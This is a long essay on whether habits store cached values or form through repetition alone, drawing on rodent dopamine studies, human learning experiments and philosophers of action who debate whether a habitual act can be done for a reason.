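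Miller and colleagues also cite evidence from the brain. Lesions can disrupt either habitual or goal-directed behaviour fairly selectively, whereas signals of model-free and model-based value largely overlap, mostly in regions that support goal-directed action. They conclude that both kinds of value belong to the goal-directed system. That stretches the term "goal-directed", because a cached value takes no account of what the agent wants now. But the overlap still suggests that researchers looking for model-free values may not have been studying habits. This fits a result from Gillan and colleagues, who found that the degree to which people's choices were model-free did not predict whether they kept working for worthless coins.

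The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) points out that the 2019 study was a computer simulation with no living subjects. The simulation shows that repetition could produce the known signs of habit, but doesn't establish that it does.

### Repeating choices that earned nothing

Nebe and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in people, with training over several days. In one task they varied how often participants chose each option separately from how much it paid. In another they told participants what to choose and paid them nothing for their choices. More frequent choice in training led to a stronger habit at test, which suggests that habits can form without any external reward. (Following an instruction correctly may be mildly satisfying, so the second task doesn't exclude every kind of reward.)

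In the same study, Nebe and colleagues compared six laboratory measures of habit, including devaluation and a two-step task, and found no evidence that they overlapped. The measures also did not correlate with people's reports of their everyday habits. Repetition evidently affects behaviour in these tasks, but it is hard to be sure that the same effect makes someone flip a light switch without thinking.

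Collins found evidence of a similar process in ordinary learning from feedback. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of several pictures, such as a cat or a cow. The computer told them truthfully whether each response was correct. Each block contained two to six pictures, each shown ten to fifteen times. People can remember the right keys for two pictures but can't hold all six in mind, so a slower process has to contribute more when there are six. Earlier models had treated that slower process as model-free learning.

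Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins looked at which one people pressed when they made a mistake. Suppose key 2 is correct for the cat, and someone has tried key 1 three times and key 3 once. If every key started with a cached value of 0.33 and the learning rate is 0.5, key 1 now has a value of about 0.04 and key 3 about 0.17. On the next error, a model-free learner should be more likely to press key 3, while a learner that only strengthens what it has done should be more likely to press key 1.

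In blocks with few pictures, people avoided the error they had made more often. With six pictures, this avoidance seemed to disappear in four of the five datasets that included such blocks. In two datasets, late errors in the larger blocks even tended to be the ones people had made more often before. Random carelessness can't easily explain this, because enough carelessness to hide the avoidance would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

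She then compared computational models, each combining working memory with a slower process, using a score that rewards good fit and penalises extra adjustable quantities. In the best model, the slow process strengthened the link between the picture and the key equally after correct and incorrect responses. This model fitted best in all six datasets with truthful feedback and in a seventh, with 34 people, in which the feedback was sometimes misleading. Letting the slow process ignore failures was not enough, because working memory still steers people away from some errors in large blocks, and something has to counteract that.

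On its own, such a process performed at chance in simulations of a choice between two gambles. When working memory also influenced the choices, the agent took the better gamble more often, and the habit-like process strengthened that choice through repetition. Its preferences came to look like those of a model-free learner, so researchers could easily mistake one for the other in simple experiments.

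Collins says she found no evidence of ordinary model-free learning in these data, but she does not claim that people never do it. A model with all three processes fitted less well than hers but could still reproduce the pattern of errors. In related tasks that tested people later and without feedback, when working memory could no longer help, their choices fitted standard accounts of reward learning.

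Collins's slow process may also not be a habit in the usual sense. *Multi-plasticities* (2023) notes that researchers have always understood habit and perseveration as distinct, though closely linked. The slow process is more than a tendency to repeat a key press, because it ties a key to a particular picture, and her models accounted for repetition separately. But it forms within a dozen or so trials, and she did not use a devaluation test. It resembles everyday habit in how it learns, though it is unclear whether it lasts as a habit does.

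### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

If the brain strengthens actions because the animal performed them, it needs a signal that an action has occurred and that the existing habit did not fully predict it. Researchers call this signal an action prediction error, and in the habit rule it is the bracketed term, c − H(s,a). On the rat's third lever press, which earned nothing, the reward prediction error was 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 and the action prediction error was 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the same press should weaken a cached value and strengthen a habit.

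Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this quantity in mice. A thirsty mouse put its nose into a central port and heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, which signalled whether to go left or right for a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose after a reward and dipped when none came, as a reward prediction error would. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward.

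Movement alone did not explain the signal in the tail. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after allowing for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal grew, even though the mice made the same movement as before. It did not change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected, whereas the response in the ventral striatum changed as a reward prediction error would.

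Greenstreet and colleagues also tested whether the signal drives learning. They used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a side in response to a sound. Over a session the mice became more inclined to choose that side, though the stimulation did not push them towards it on the same trial. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice also showed no preference for a place where they received the stimulation, so it apparently did not work by being pleasant. These experiments provide better evidence than recordings alone could, although the groups were small, with at most ten mice in each stimulation test.

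The tail of the striatum seems to take over an action that the mouse first learned in another way. Switching off its output neurons had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were getting more than 65 per cent of trials right. In a simulation, an agent that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, while one that learned from both action and reward prediction errors learned faster than one that used reward alone. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, describes the eventual result as relying on "your default policy of what you've done in the past".

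Researchers have not settled how to interpret the signal. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice. They suggest that different dopamine cells may carry the two signals. *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior*, another study of mice, also found that dopamine in the auditory part of the striatum does not appear to encode reward prediction error. But it reports that dopamine responded to the tones themselves, more strongly when they were ambiguous, and that it responded more strongly to reward than to its absence. Greenstreet and colleagues found no significant response to the sounds when they were played separately from the choice.

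Collingwood fitted several models to the Greenstreet recordings and found that action prediction errors described them better than reward prediction errors did. She also reanalysed Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, in which people responded under time pressure, and found that value-free links between stimulus and response best described most participants. Her supervisor, Rafal Bogacz, had proposed a version of the theory, so it would be useful for someone with less stake in it to repeat the comparison.

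None of this shows that the mice had formed habits in the sense that devaluation tests measure. The mice still wanted the rewards, and going to the correct port got them. The theory predicts that the links in the tail would persist after the mouse was no longer thirsty. To test this, an experimenter could let well-trained mice drink their fill and then compare those with and without a working tail.

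### The case for keeping values

Dopamine remains a good reason to think that animals learn values of some kind. In the ventral striatum of Greenstreet's mice, the response to the cue grew with training, as it should if the cue comes to predict reward. The evidence for action prediction errors does not undermine the evidence for these signals. Dopamine may also signal other kinds of error. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats and found that it tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward.

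Behavioural evidence also gives some support to the idea that habits store values. One rival explanation of apparently model-free choice is that people plan, but treat a practised sequence of actions as a single unit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports a variant of the two-step task that separates the two explanations. People planned over sequences but also used model-free learning. The study concludes that habits probably consist of several strategies, which would help to explain why different tests of habit agree so poorly.

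Two recent studies cast doubt on the usual account of how people update values. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analysed a large dataset of human reward learning and found that successful models needed richer memories of the past than a running estimate of reward. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examined people choosing among four options that gave 1 to 100 points. They were best described as replacing the chosen option's value with its latest reward, rather than adjusting it gradually. This counts against ordinary model-free learning, but it doesn't support value-free habits, because someone who remembers that an option just gave 80 points has stored a value.

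The most plausible models keep both kinds of learning. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the critic still predicts reward after training, but the value-based actor's links fade and the value-free links select the action. An expert mouse would still store values, but they would no longer determine which way it turned. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes another combination, in which a simple default policy learns to imitate a more deliberate one. The default policy copies the probabilities behind the deliberate choices instead of the single action that resulted. If deliberation gives the lever a probability of 0.6, the default moves towards 0.6 even on a trial when the agent happens to pull the chain.

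The evidence for learning by repetition is now strong enough that one can't assume a habit contains a cached value. The evidence that established human habits contain no cached value is weaker, because the clearest experiments on people are short and the brain evidence comes from mice. Learning by reward could also help form a habit that repetition then maintains.

### What repetition leaves out

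If the light switch habit is value-free, its strength depends only on how regularly the person has flipped the switch, not on how well that turned out. Suppose her flatmate flipped it just as often because their landlord insisted on a lit room, though the glare hurt his eyes. Their habits would be equally strong, but their cached values could differ greatly. To explain either habit by what the person cared about, one would have to know why that person began flipping the switch.

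Greenstreet and colleagues think value-free links are still indirectly sensitive to value, because they form through repetition of actions "initially taken in pursuit of value". They suggest that such a link can even be seen as storing an action's long-term value. This is reasonable if the animal mostly repeated what had served it well. It is less convincing for the people in Collins's experiment who repeated their mistakes. Their wish to answer correctly explains why they pressed a key at all, but not why they kept returning to one wrong key rather than the other. The only explanation may be that they guessed that key early on.

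Repetition can also move a habit further and further from the values that started it. If a person habitually flips the light switch when she enters the nursery and the light wakes the baby, the cached value of flipping the switch falls, but a value-free habit gets stronger because she has flipped it once more. Amitai Shenhav, one of the model's designers, told The Brown Daily Herald that if habits are mainly value-based, relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to change them. If they are value-free, she has to enter the nursery repeatedly without flipping the switch. With a learning rate of 0.2, doing this on three evenings would roughly halve a habit strength of 0.9, while regretting the light would not change it.

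## Can a habitual action be done for a reason?

A woman drives to work by the same route every weekday. On Monday she turns left at a junction while thinking about something else, and carries on to the office. On Sunday she sets out to visit a friend and should go straight on at the same junction, but she turns left and is halfway to the office before she notices. She knew it was Sunday and would have said so if asked. (If she had mistaken the day, she would have been acting for a reason, though one based on a false belief.) Most people would say that she turned left for a reason on Monday but not on Sunday. Yet she paid equally little attention both times, and the same habit may have caused both turns.

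Donald Davidson gave the most influential account of acting for a reason in his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. For Davidson, a reason is a belief paired with a "pro-attitude", which is a desire or any other attitude in favour of something. The driver wants to get to work and believes that turning left will take her there. This pair explains her turn if it makes sense of the turn, by showing what appealed to her about it, and also causes it. Suppose she would also like some bread and there is a bakery on the way. That desire makes sense of the left turn too, but it doesn't explain the turn unless it helped to cause it.

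A desire and belief may make sense of an action and cause it without being the agent's reason for it. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope. He knows that he could achieve this by loosening his hold, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens it. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Davidson thought that a reason has to cause an action through practical reasoning, and he doubted that anyone could say in general what this requires.

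Later causal theorists usually add an intention, a commitment to a plan. *Habit and Intention* (Douskos, 2017) describes the resulting view, which philosophers call the standard story of action, where a present intention starts, sustains and guides the action. An action can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. On Sunday the driver may intentionally turn left and, by doing so, unintentionally set off for the office.

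### Why habit is a hard case

On Monday, the driver's desire and belief clearly make sense of what she does, but it is less clear that they cause it. Since a habit can outlast the desire for its outcome, her response can't depend entirely on what she wants now. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, discuss Ji and Wood's finding that, among people with strong habits, past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than stated intentions do. Ji and Wood suggested that these people's intentions may play no part in producing the behaviour. The finding alone doesn't establish this, because past behaviour may be a more reliable measure than a report of what someone intends.

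Douskos separates two problems for the causal theory. One concerns the steps within an activity. Someone tying her shoelaces pulls a loop a certain distance without intending that particular movement. Causal theorists reply that her intention to tie the laces sets off the movements, which makes them intentional indirectly. (The philosopher Markos Valaris objects that her intention may also raise her heart rate, which she doesn't do intentionally.)

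The other problem concerns how an activity begins. Someone may wake up and head for the bathroom to rinse her face without having formed any intention to do so. Her movements then serve no larger intention, so on the causal theory she would not be acting at all. Douskos thinks that philosophers have neglected this problem because they confuse habit with skill. A habit can explain why someone does something, whereas a pianist's skill explains how she plays a piece but not why she sits down to play it tonight.

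The Monday commute is a relatively easy case for the causal theory, because the driver presumably left the house intending to go to work. Her left turn could count as a step in carrying out that intention, just as pulling the loop is a step in tying the laces.

### Habit without reasons

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), would not have looked for a reason behind a habitual action. *Habitual agency* (Owens 2017) quotes his remark that "an action done from pure habit is one that is not done on purpose". Ryle contrasted habits with intelligent capacities, and used the word "habit" only for behaviour that doesn't involve thought. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a desire that led the driver to turn the wheel, since she would not have needed to think about what she was doing.

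People can deliberate about an action and still do it from habit. Hornett (2023), in *The Force of Habit*, gives the example of someone who runs once a week, usually on Monday. One week he is busy on Monday, considers whether and when to run, and settles on Tuesday. It would be odd to deny that he still runs from habit. Hornett also imagines a boss who habitually fires someone when he is angry. One day he stops to consider whom to fire, and chooses the employee he dislikes most. His habit explains why he fired anyone at all, even though his deliberation explains his choice of employee.

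Ryle could protect his claim by answering that neither man acts from *pure* habit, but the claim would then apply to much less of what people ordinarily call habit. In his doctoral thesis, *Familiar Paths* (2021), Hornett argues against Ryle that habits can affect the reasons for which people act, and are more than tendencies to behave mindlessly.

Bill Pollard accepts that habitual actions often don't have reasons behind them, but denies that this makes them mindless or irrational. In *Habits in action* (2002), he describes habitual action as repeated, automatic and under the agent's control. A driver who turns left out of habit doesn't deliberate about it, but she could stop herself. Pollard thinks Davidson's followers have treated deliberate action as the only model of rational action, and so have wrongly assumed that every rational action must be done for a reason. In *Explaining Actions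 With Habits* (2006), he argues that we can explain an action by citing a habit, meaning a pattern of behaviour that the agent regularly performs in certain circumstances and that has become automatic through repetition. We do this when we say that someone missed a turning "out of habit". He thinks the same kind of explanation could cover much ordinary behaviour that causes no trouble, such as getting dressed and having breakfast.

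Douskos agrees that we can explain an action by habit without mentioning a belief or desire. But he thinks that someone dressing on a working day usually also has a reason, which is to get ready for work. Her habit and her reason both explain why she gets dressed, and the reason is generally more informative. Brett (1981) likewise argues in *Human Habits* that we can explain the same behaviour by both a rule and a habit. A driver may stop at a red light from habit and also because the law requires it.

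Pollard also needs to say more about how habits explain actions. Hornett compares this to explaining why someone takes painkillers. A theory of pain would be unsatisfactory if it showed that the person's pain was relevant but not why. Similarly, the driver turned left because she usually turns left there, but we would still like to know why having done so before leads her to do so now. The psychological theories of cached values and learned links between situation and response offer possible answers, but they don't settle whether the resulting action is rational.

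### Intentions that arise automatically

One way to defend the causal theory is to deny that intentions have to come from deliberation. Randolph Clarke did this in 2010 with the example of Sam, who shaves every working day. Sam wants to look clean-shaven at work and believes that he has to shave to do so. For these reasons, he has adopted a policy of shaving, which is a general intention to shave whenever certain circumstances arise. When he finishes breakfast, he acquires, without further thought, an intention to shave, which then guides his shaving. Fridland similarly suggests that people automatically form an intention to brush their teeth as they approach the sink.

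On this account, the driver has a reason for turning left on Monday even if she doesn't think about work. Her general intention to drive to work by this route produces a particular intention to do so that morning, and that intention causes her to turn left.

Douskos's first objection is that habits also produce mistakes like the one on Sunday. If habits work by producing intentions, the driver's habit should have given her an intention to drive to work, and she would then have driven there intentionally. But most philosophers who have discussed such slips agree that they are unintentional.

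Clarke's defenders could say that the driver did form an intention to go to work, which conflicted with her plan to visit a friend. Douskos replies that intentions, unlike desires, are supposed to fit with the agent's other intentions and beliefs. A person can have inconsistent intentions if she reasons badly or has a false belief, but the driver's mistake is different, because she hasn't reasoned at all. Someone might even take the usual road while knowing it is closed.

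This reply isn't decisive. A rule about how intentions should fit together doesn't show that they always do, and a person who isn't thinking about her plans seems likely to form intentions that don't. Douskos is more persuasive when he questions whether the proposed state is still an intention. It arises without thought, may escape the agent's notice, and takes no account of her other plans, so it has little in common with ordinary intentions except that it causes an action. We would need evidence that such a state exists, beyond the fact that the causal theory requires it.

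He also asks where these intentions stop. If someone automatically forms an intention to put on her shoes and another to tie the laces, it is unclear why she wouldn't form one for every movement of her fingers. Clarke could say that the finger movements need no intentions because a practised person performs them automatically. But her whole morning routine may be equally automatic, and the theory would then treat putting on her shoes as it treats a finger movement. That would make it hard to say that she puts on her shoes *in order to* go to work.

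Policies raise another difficulty, because people have habits that they reject or have never noticed. Sam might reach for the sugar although he has resolved to stop taking it in his tea. He has no policy of taking sugar, but he may still take it intentionally. Davidson's original theory explains this example better than Clarke's, because Sam presumably still likes sweet tea and a desire can conflict with a resolution. Sam's habit of shaving his right cheek first is harder to explain, because he has no particular reason to do so and may not know that he does.

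Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly propose a related defence, in which unconscious mental states and processes supply the reasons. A jazz musician doesn't deliberate over each note, but his playing can still respond to musical considerations. Kalis and Ometto ask what justifies the assumption that these unconscious causes are present exactly when we want to call an action intentional. They also think the climber is a special problem for this defence. To exclude his case, causal theorists usually require the agent to reason about what to do, or to regard her reasons as reasons. Railton and Arpaly can't easily require this, because they want to explain actions in which the agent does neither.

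A causal theorist might instead require the behaviour to be sensitive to changes in the reason. The musician changes what he plays when the harmony changes, whereas the climber's nerves would give way whether or not he thought he had reason to let go. This seems a promising way to explain skilled action, but it is less useful for habits, because outcome-devaluation tests measure this kind of sensitivity and a habit is a response that fails them.

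### Asking the agent why

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that someone acts intentionally if the question "Why are you doing that?", meant as a request for her reason, applies to what she is doing. Anscombe did not look for a mental state that comes before the action. The question doesn't apply if the person replies, "I didn't know I was doing that", as someone might who has leant against a doorbell without realising it. Nor does it apply if she knows only from hearing the bell that she is ringing it, because in Anscombe's view people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves.

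This knowledge includes how the steps of an action serve its purpose. Kalis and Ometto imagine a cook who reaches for an onion because she is cutting onions, cuts onions because she is making risotto, and makes risotto because she is preparing Christmas dinner. She knows what she is doing throughout without having to rehearse this plan before each movement, just as people know many things they aren't currently thinking about.

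Kalis and Ometto use this account to explain how a habitual action can be done for a reason. Someone who runs at nine each morning may reach for her shoes without deliberating. If she knows that she is reaching for them to go running, she is acting for a reason, even though the time on the clock triggered the response. By contrast, they describe a group of Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and unthinkingly marched away in perfect formation. If the soldiers didn't realise they were marching in formation, they couldn't have said why they were doing it, and so they were not doing it intentionally.

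There is evidence that people sometimes misreport why they acted, so they might be inventing their answers. Kalis and Ometto reply that a person can be wrong about the psychological causes of her choice and still know what she was trying to do. This is plausible for many actions, but it relies on Anscombe's view that what someone does intentionally depends on what she takes herself to be doing. Kalis and Ometto acknowledge that they don't argue independently for that view in their paper.

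A runner with an injured knee is a harder case. She decided yesterday not to run, but at nine this morning she reaches for her shoes. Kalis and Ometto say that if she can answer "I want to go running", she is acting for a reason. Perhaps she has changed her mind, or perhaps the question will remind her of her decision. But suppose she says, "I'm going for a run... oh, my knee." Her first words may describe what she usually reaches for her shoes to do, rather than anything she wants this morning. The answer comes easily because she has done this so often. If such an answer were enough, a habit could pass Anscombe's test even when it no longer matched what the person wanted.

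The test also does not completely avoid Davidson's question about causes. Suppose the driver says on Monday that she is going to work, though she would also like some bread. If her answer is correct, something must make work, rather than bread, her reason for driving. Kalis and Ometto say that an agent's understanding of what she is doing guides her movements as she acts. This seems right for the cook, who would stop reaching for onions if she had enough. It is uncertain whether the driver's understanding guides her hands at the junction if she is thinking about something else.

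### Can the habit itself justify the act?

Owens thinks that a habit can make sense of an action even if the agent sees nothing good in the action itself. He imagines that Sarah meets an author at a party, who asks her about a chapter of his book that she disliked. Telling the truth will hurt his feelings, embarrass the people around them and do nothing for the book. Sarah thinks, "I'm no liar", and tells him that she had reservations. She has thought about what to do without weighing the reasons for and against.

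He argues that Sarah is not following a policy. People adopt a policy for reasons that favour the whole pattern of behaviour, and it makes no sense to continue once they know those reasons no longer hold. If someone runs every morning to add five years to her life, and learns that running is more likely to cause a seizure, she should reconsider. A habit may have no such reasons behind it. Someone might walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday for a break from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday she has a habit of walking daily, although she never adopted a policy of doing so.

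According to Owens, Sarah's answer makes sense because she doesn't regard truthfulness as worthless. She need not think about its value when she speaks, but if she judged truthfulness worthless, she would not let the habit pre-empt deliberation. The habit must also be something that could be valuable for its own sake. If it were valuable only for its effects, its value could not make sense of an action that she knew would lack them.

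Sarah may see something good in telling the truth on this occasion. A critic could say that she thinks it good to be honest with the author, even if no further benefit follows. Owens would answer that a character trait's value doesn't automatically make each action that displays it valuable, but he admits that habit is rarely the only motive. His argument also covers only some habits. He sets aside automatic routines, such as repeatedly probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue, because he regards them as unintentional, and few people value their route to work for its own sake.

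Hornett proposes that the familiarity of a habitual action is a reason to do it. On his view, someone with a habit tends to act for this reason, and a feeling of familiarity makes her aware of it. Suppose Bert always has lunch at the same diner. Other places may be better, but he knows what to expect at the diner, so eating there is less of a risk. This gives him some reason to go, even if he has a stronger reason to try somewhere else.

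Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, also argues that repetition can help to explain what someone does in ways other than by making the action automatic. In his example, which Hornett discusses, Helen always stays at the same London hotel and has grown fond of it. She learns that other hotels are cheaper, thinks it over, and chooses her usual one because she feels at home there. Her past visits have given her a motive that a new visitor would not have.

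Owens's account suggests an objection to Hornett. Someone acting out of habit doesn't normally count the habit in favour of what she is doing. If she chooses the usual option because it will save time or feel more comfortable, she is weighing reasons, which habit is supposed to make unnecessary. Hornett replies that a feeling can move someone without becoming a premise in her reasoning. Pain, for example, can make a person pull her hand away before she considers whether to. He adds that the feeling of familiarity usually stays in the background, and can move people even when the familiar thing seems stale or dull.

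That reply explains how familiarity could influence an automatic action, but it doesn't show that people who act from habit are usually responding to familiarity *as a reason*. The psychological evidence that repetition strengthens a response is equally compatible with the feeling of familiarity merely accompanying that response. Familiarity is also a limited reason. It could explain why the driver takes this road on Monday when another is just as short, but not why she goes to the office, which she does because she has a job there.

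### Comparing the two drives

The accounts give the following verdicts on the two drives.

| Account | Driving to work on Monday | Driving towards work on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | For a reason, if her desire and belief cause it in the right way | For no reason |
| Ryle | Not on purpose, to the extent that it is pure habit | Not on purpose |
| Pollard | Rational, though perhaps not for a reason | Habit explains it |
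| Clarke | Intentional, because of a general intention | Intentional if the habit produces an intention |
| Kalis and Ometto | For a reason, if she knows what the drive is for | Depends on whether she could say why |
| Douskos | Habit and her reasons both explain it | Only habit explains it |
| Owens | Intentional, because she sees some good in it | Unintentional |
| Hornett | For a reason, which includes familiarity | A mistaken feeling of familiarity moves her |

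Some of these verdicts come from applying an account to a case its author didn't discuss. Pollard, for instance, would presumably call only Monday's drive rational, but the habit is the same on both days, so the difference would have to come from whether the drive serves the driver's plans. Owens would probably classify an entirely automatic left turn with the tongue movements, even on Monday.

Clarke's account faces a dilemma. If the habit produced an intention on Sunday, the mistake was intentional after all. If it didn't, something other than an intention turned the wheel, and the same thing may have turned it on Monday. Monday's turn could still have involved an intention, because similar movements can have different causes, as when a person blinks on purpose or by reflex. But if habit is enough to produce the turn on Sunday, there is less need to suppose that Monday's turn required an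 intention of its own.

Hornett can explain why habits go wrong. In his example, someone takes out her house keys at a friend's door because this wrongly feels like the familiar thing to do there. The driver's case is less clear, because turning left at this junction really is familiar to her. If her habit is simply to turn left there, familiarity gives her a weak but genuine reason to do so on Sunday. If her habit is to turn left *on the way to work*, the feeling is misleading and she has only an apparent reason. The second description fits the ordinary view that she had no reason to turn. But she would probably feel the same on Sunday as on a workday, so the two days would differ in whether the feeling was accurate.

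Douskos goes further and says that nothing about the agent distinguishes a similar slip from the usual drive to work. That seems too strong, because the driver plans to go to work on Monday and to visit a friend on Sunday. We need to know whether this difference affects what she does at the junction.

The answer can depend on the comparison. Suppose that she turns left at the junction on all of 100 trips to work, on 4 of 100 trips to her friend's house, by mistake, and on 90 of 100 drives with no destination in mind. Planning to go to work then makes a left turn much more likely than planning to visit her friend does, but only slightly more likely than having no destination does. On these figures, her plans affect the turn mainly by stopping the habit when it would take her the wrong way.

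Her plans would then work like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. The instructor may do nothing for most of the lesson, but the car still goes only where the instructor allows. A causal theorist could say that the driver's plan controls Monday's left turn in this way, because it would have stopped her if the turn had been wrong. This defence works only if she was paying enough attention for the plan to have an effect. Sunday's mistake suggests that when she is distracted enough, she turns left whatever her plans are. If she was just as distracted on Monday, her plan wasn't controlling the turn.

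Treating the two journeys differently is easier to justify. On Monday, she got into the car because she wanted to go to work, and she would have gone back if she had missed the turning. On Sunday, she got into the car to visit a friend, and gave up the route to the office once she noticed where she was going. Hornett points out that someone who asks "Why did you cross your legs?" may want any of several explanations, depending on what they are contrasting the action with. The driver went to the office on Monday instead of staying at home because she wanted to get to work, but habit may better explain why she turned left at the junction instead of driving straight on.

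Monday's turn suits her plan because she acquired the habit by turning left on her way to work, and she is usually going there again when she reaches the junction. The match is therefore not just luck, though Davidson's climber might make one wonder whether it is. But Sunday's turn came from the same history of successful journeys, so if that history gives her a reason on Monday, we need to explain why it doesn't give her one on Sunday too.

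## Does a history of reward supply a reason?

The driver's two left turns raise the question of whether a history of success can supply a reason by itself. Psychologists face much the same problem with animals. A rat can't say why it presses a lever, so an experimenter must infer whether it has a reason from what it has learned and what it does.

### The belief-and-desire test

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a test they first proposed in 1990. They argue that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires unless experiments show that the action depends on a belief about what it causes and a desire for that effect. The belief and desire must also together make the action rational. A rat that presses a lever because it wants pellets and believes that pressing brings them has a reason in roughly Davidson's sense.

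*Actions and Habits* (2018) explains how psychologists test for each part. They test for the desire by devaluing the outcome. To test for the belief, they have to show that the action changed because of what the animal knows about the action's effects. A rat that fell ill after eating pellets might press the lever less because the whole chamber now disgusts it, without any belief about pressing. The design with two levers and two foods also helps to exclude this explanation, since disgust at the chamber would reduce pressing on both levers.

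An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike fails the test. It may still know what the lever produces. But that knowledge, together with what the rat now wants, gives it a reason not to press, so the knowledge can't explain why it does.

The test is about what an action depends on, so an agent can fail it even when she wants the outcome. On an ordinary evening, the person at the light switch does want light. But if she would have flipped the switch just as readily without wanting it, there is little reason to say that she flipped it because she wanted light. It is hard to know how often this happens. According to *Actions and Habits*, goal-directed and habitual control operate in parallel and add together, so her wish for light may contribute to a movement that habit alone could have produced.

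### Allen and Bekoff's objections

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a single belief or desire in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing, one can always suppose that it has some further belief, or that the experimenter didn't change the desire she meant to change. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, and give an example from Dickinson's work with rats that had learned to get sugar solution. One would expect a switch from hunger to thirst to change how much the rats wanted the solution. Their behaviour did change, but only if they had already had a chance to consume the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who left out that step would have wrongly concluded that the rats' desires did not affect their behaviour.

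Heyes and Dickinson therefore claim only that their test is useful in practice. They think we need some such test because it is so easy to explain behaviour by belief and desire. One could say that a sunflower turning towards the sun, or a mimosa responding to touch, is doing what it wants. Unless we can say when an explanation of this kind would be wrong, giving one for a rat tells us very little.

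Allen and Bekoff also suggested that an animal might persist in a useless action because of an understandable mistake. They were thinking of omission schedules, in which an action cancels a reward that would otherwise have arrived. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks kept approaching a food bowl although moving away from it would have worked better. They still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which was perhaps enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl works.

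Heyes and Dickinson reply with data from a pigeon. A small visual signal had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. Since the signal no longer led to food, the bird gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again. The bird then resumed pecking and lost the food again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely. A belief that pecking brings food should have weakened when food came only on trials without a peck. Instead, getting food on those trials made the bird start pecking again.

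The pigeon's behaviour is also less sensible than a habit. A model-free learner would store a value for pecking and a value for holding back. The value of pecking would fall towards zero and the value of holding back would rise towards that of the food, so the learner would stop pecking for good. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas describes responses like the pigeon's as Pavlovian, meaning that a stimulus triggers behaviour that evolved and did not have to be learned. The pigeon learned what the signal predicted, but it did not learn to peck. By contrast, a habit of the kind Thorndike described forms because of what the action brought about, which is why it can seem to come with a reason for the action.

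Allen and Bekoff also doubted that beliefs and desires affect behaviour only through practical reasoning. An action might therefore fail the test and still be evidence of a mental state with content, perhaps a predator's "search image" of its prey or a bee's "cognitive map". Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could tell that such a state was present. Evolution makes animals behave suitably in the situations they usually meet, whether or not they represent anything, so to find out whether an animal's own states are guiding it sensibly, we have to put it in an unusual situation and see what it does. The dark nursery is such a situation for a habit, though learning, not evolution, has fitted the behaviour to the usual case.

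### Dretske on what set up the connection

Fred Dretske thought that learning makes a great difference. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his theory of action as three conditions:

- Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

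Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in front of the bird, its visual system enters a particular state. The bird tries the pellets and likes them, and this strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred with grey stones instead, the connection would not have formed. Dretske would say that the bird now uses the state as an indicator of red pellets, and that being in the state amounts to thinking that red pellets are there. What the bird thinks then helps to explain what it does, since the connection exists partly because of what the state indicated.

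Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers a behaviour from what he called the structuring cause, which set up the connection between the trigger and the behaviour. If someone asks why a doorbell rang, we could answer that a visitor pressed the button or that an electrician wired the button to a bell instead of a lamp. Both answers are correct, but the second explains why pressing the button rings a bell. In the bird, the visual state triggers the peck, and the earlier meals are why that state leads to pecking instead of some other movement. What the state indicates matters to the explanation based on earlier meals, but once the connection exists, the same brain activity would move the beak whatever it had once indicated.

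Suppose that the bird eats some red pellets elsewhere, falls ill, and comes to dislike them, but pecks at the next one out of habit. It still meets all of Dretske's conditions. Its visual state correlates with red pellets, it learned to peck in that state, and it learned to do so partly because of the correlation. The peck therefore counts as an action governed by a true thought, although the conditions do not require the bird to want the pellet.

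The person at the nursery door is in the same position. Something in her registers a dark doorway, and it moves her hand because flipping a switch at dark doorways used to help. Dretske's theory can explain why she reaches for the switch at a dark doorway and not a bright one. Heyes and Dickinson would still require a desire, and her only relevant desire is for the room to stay dark.

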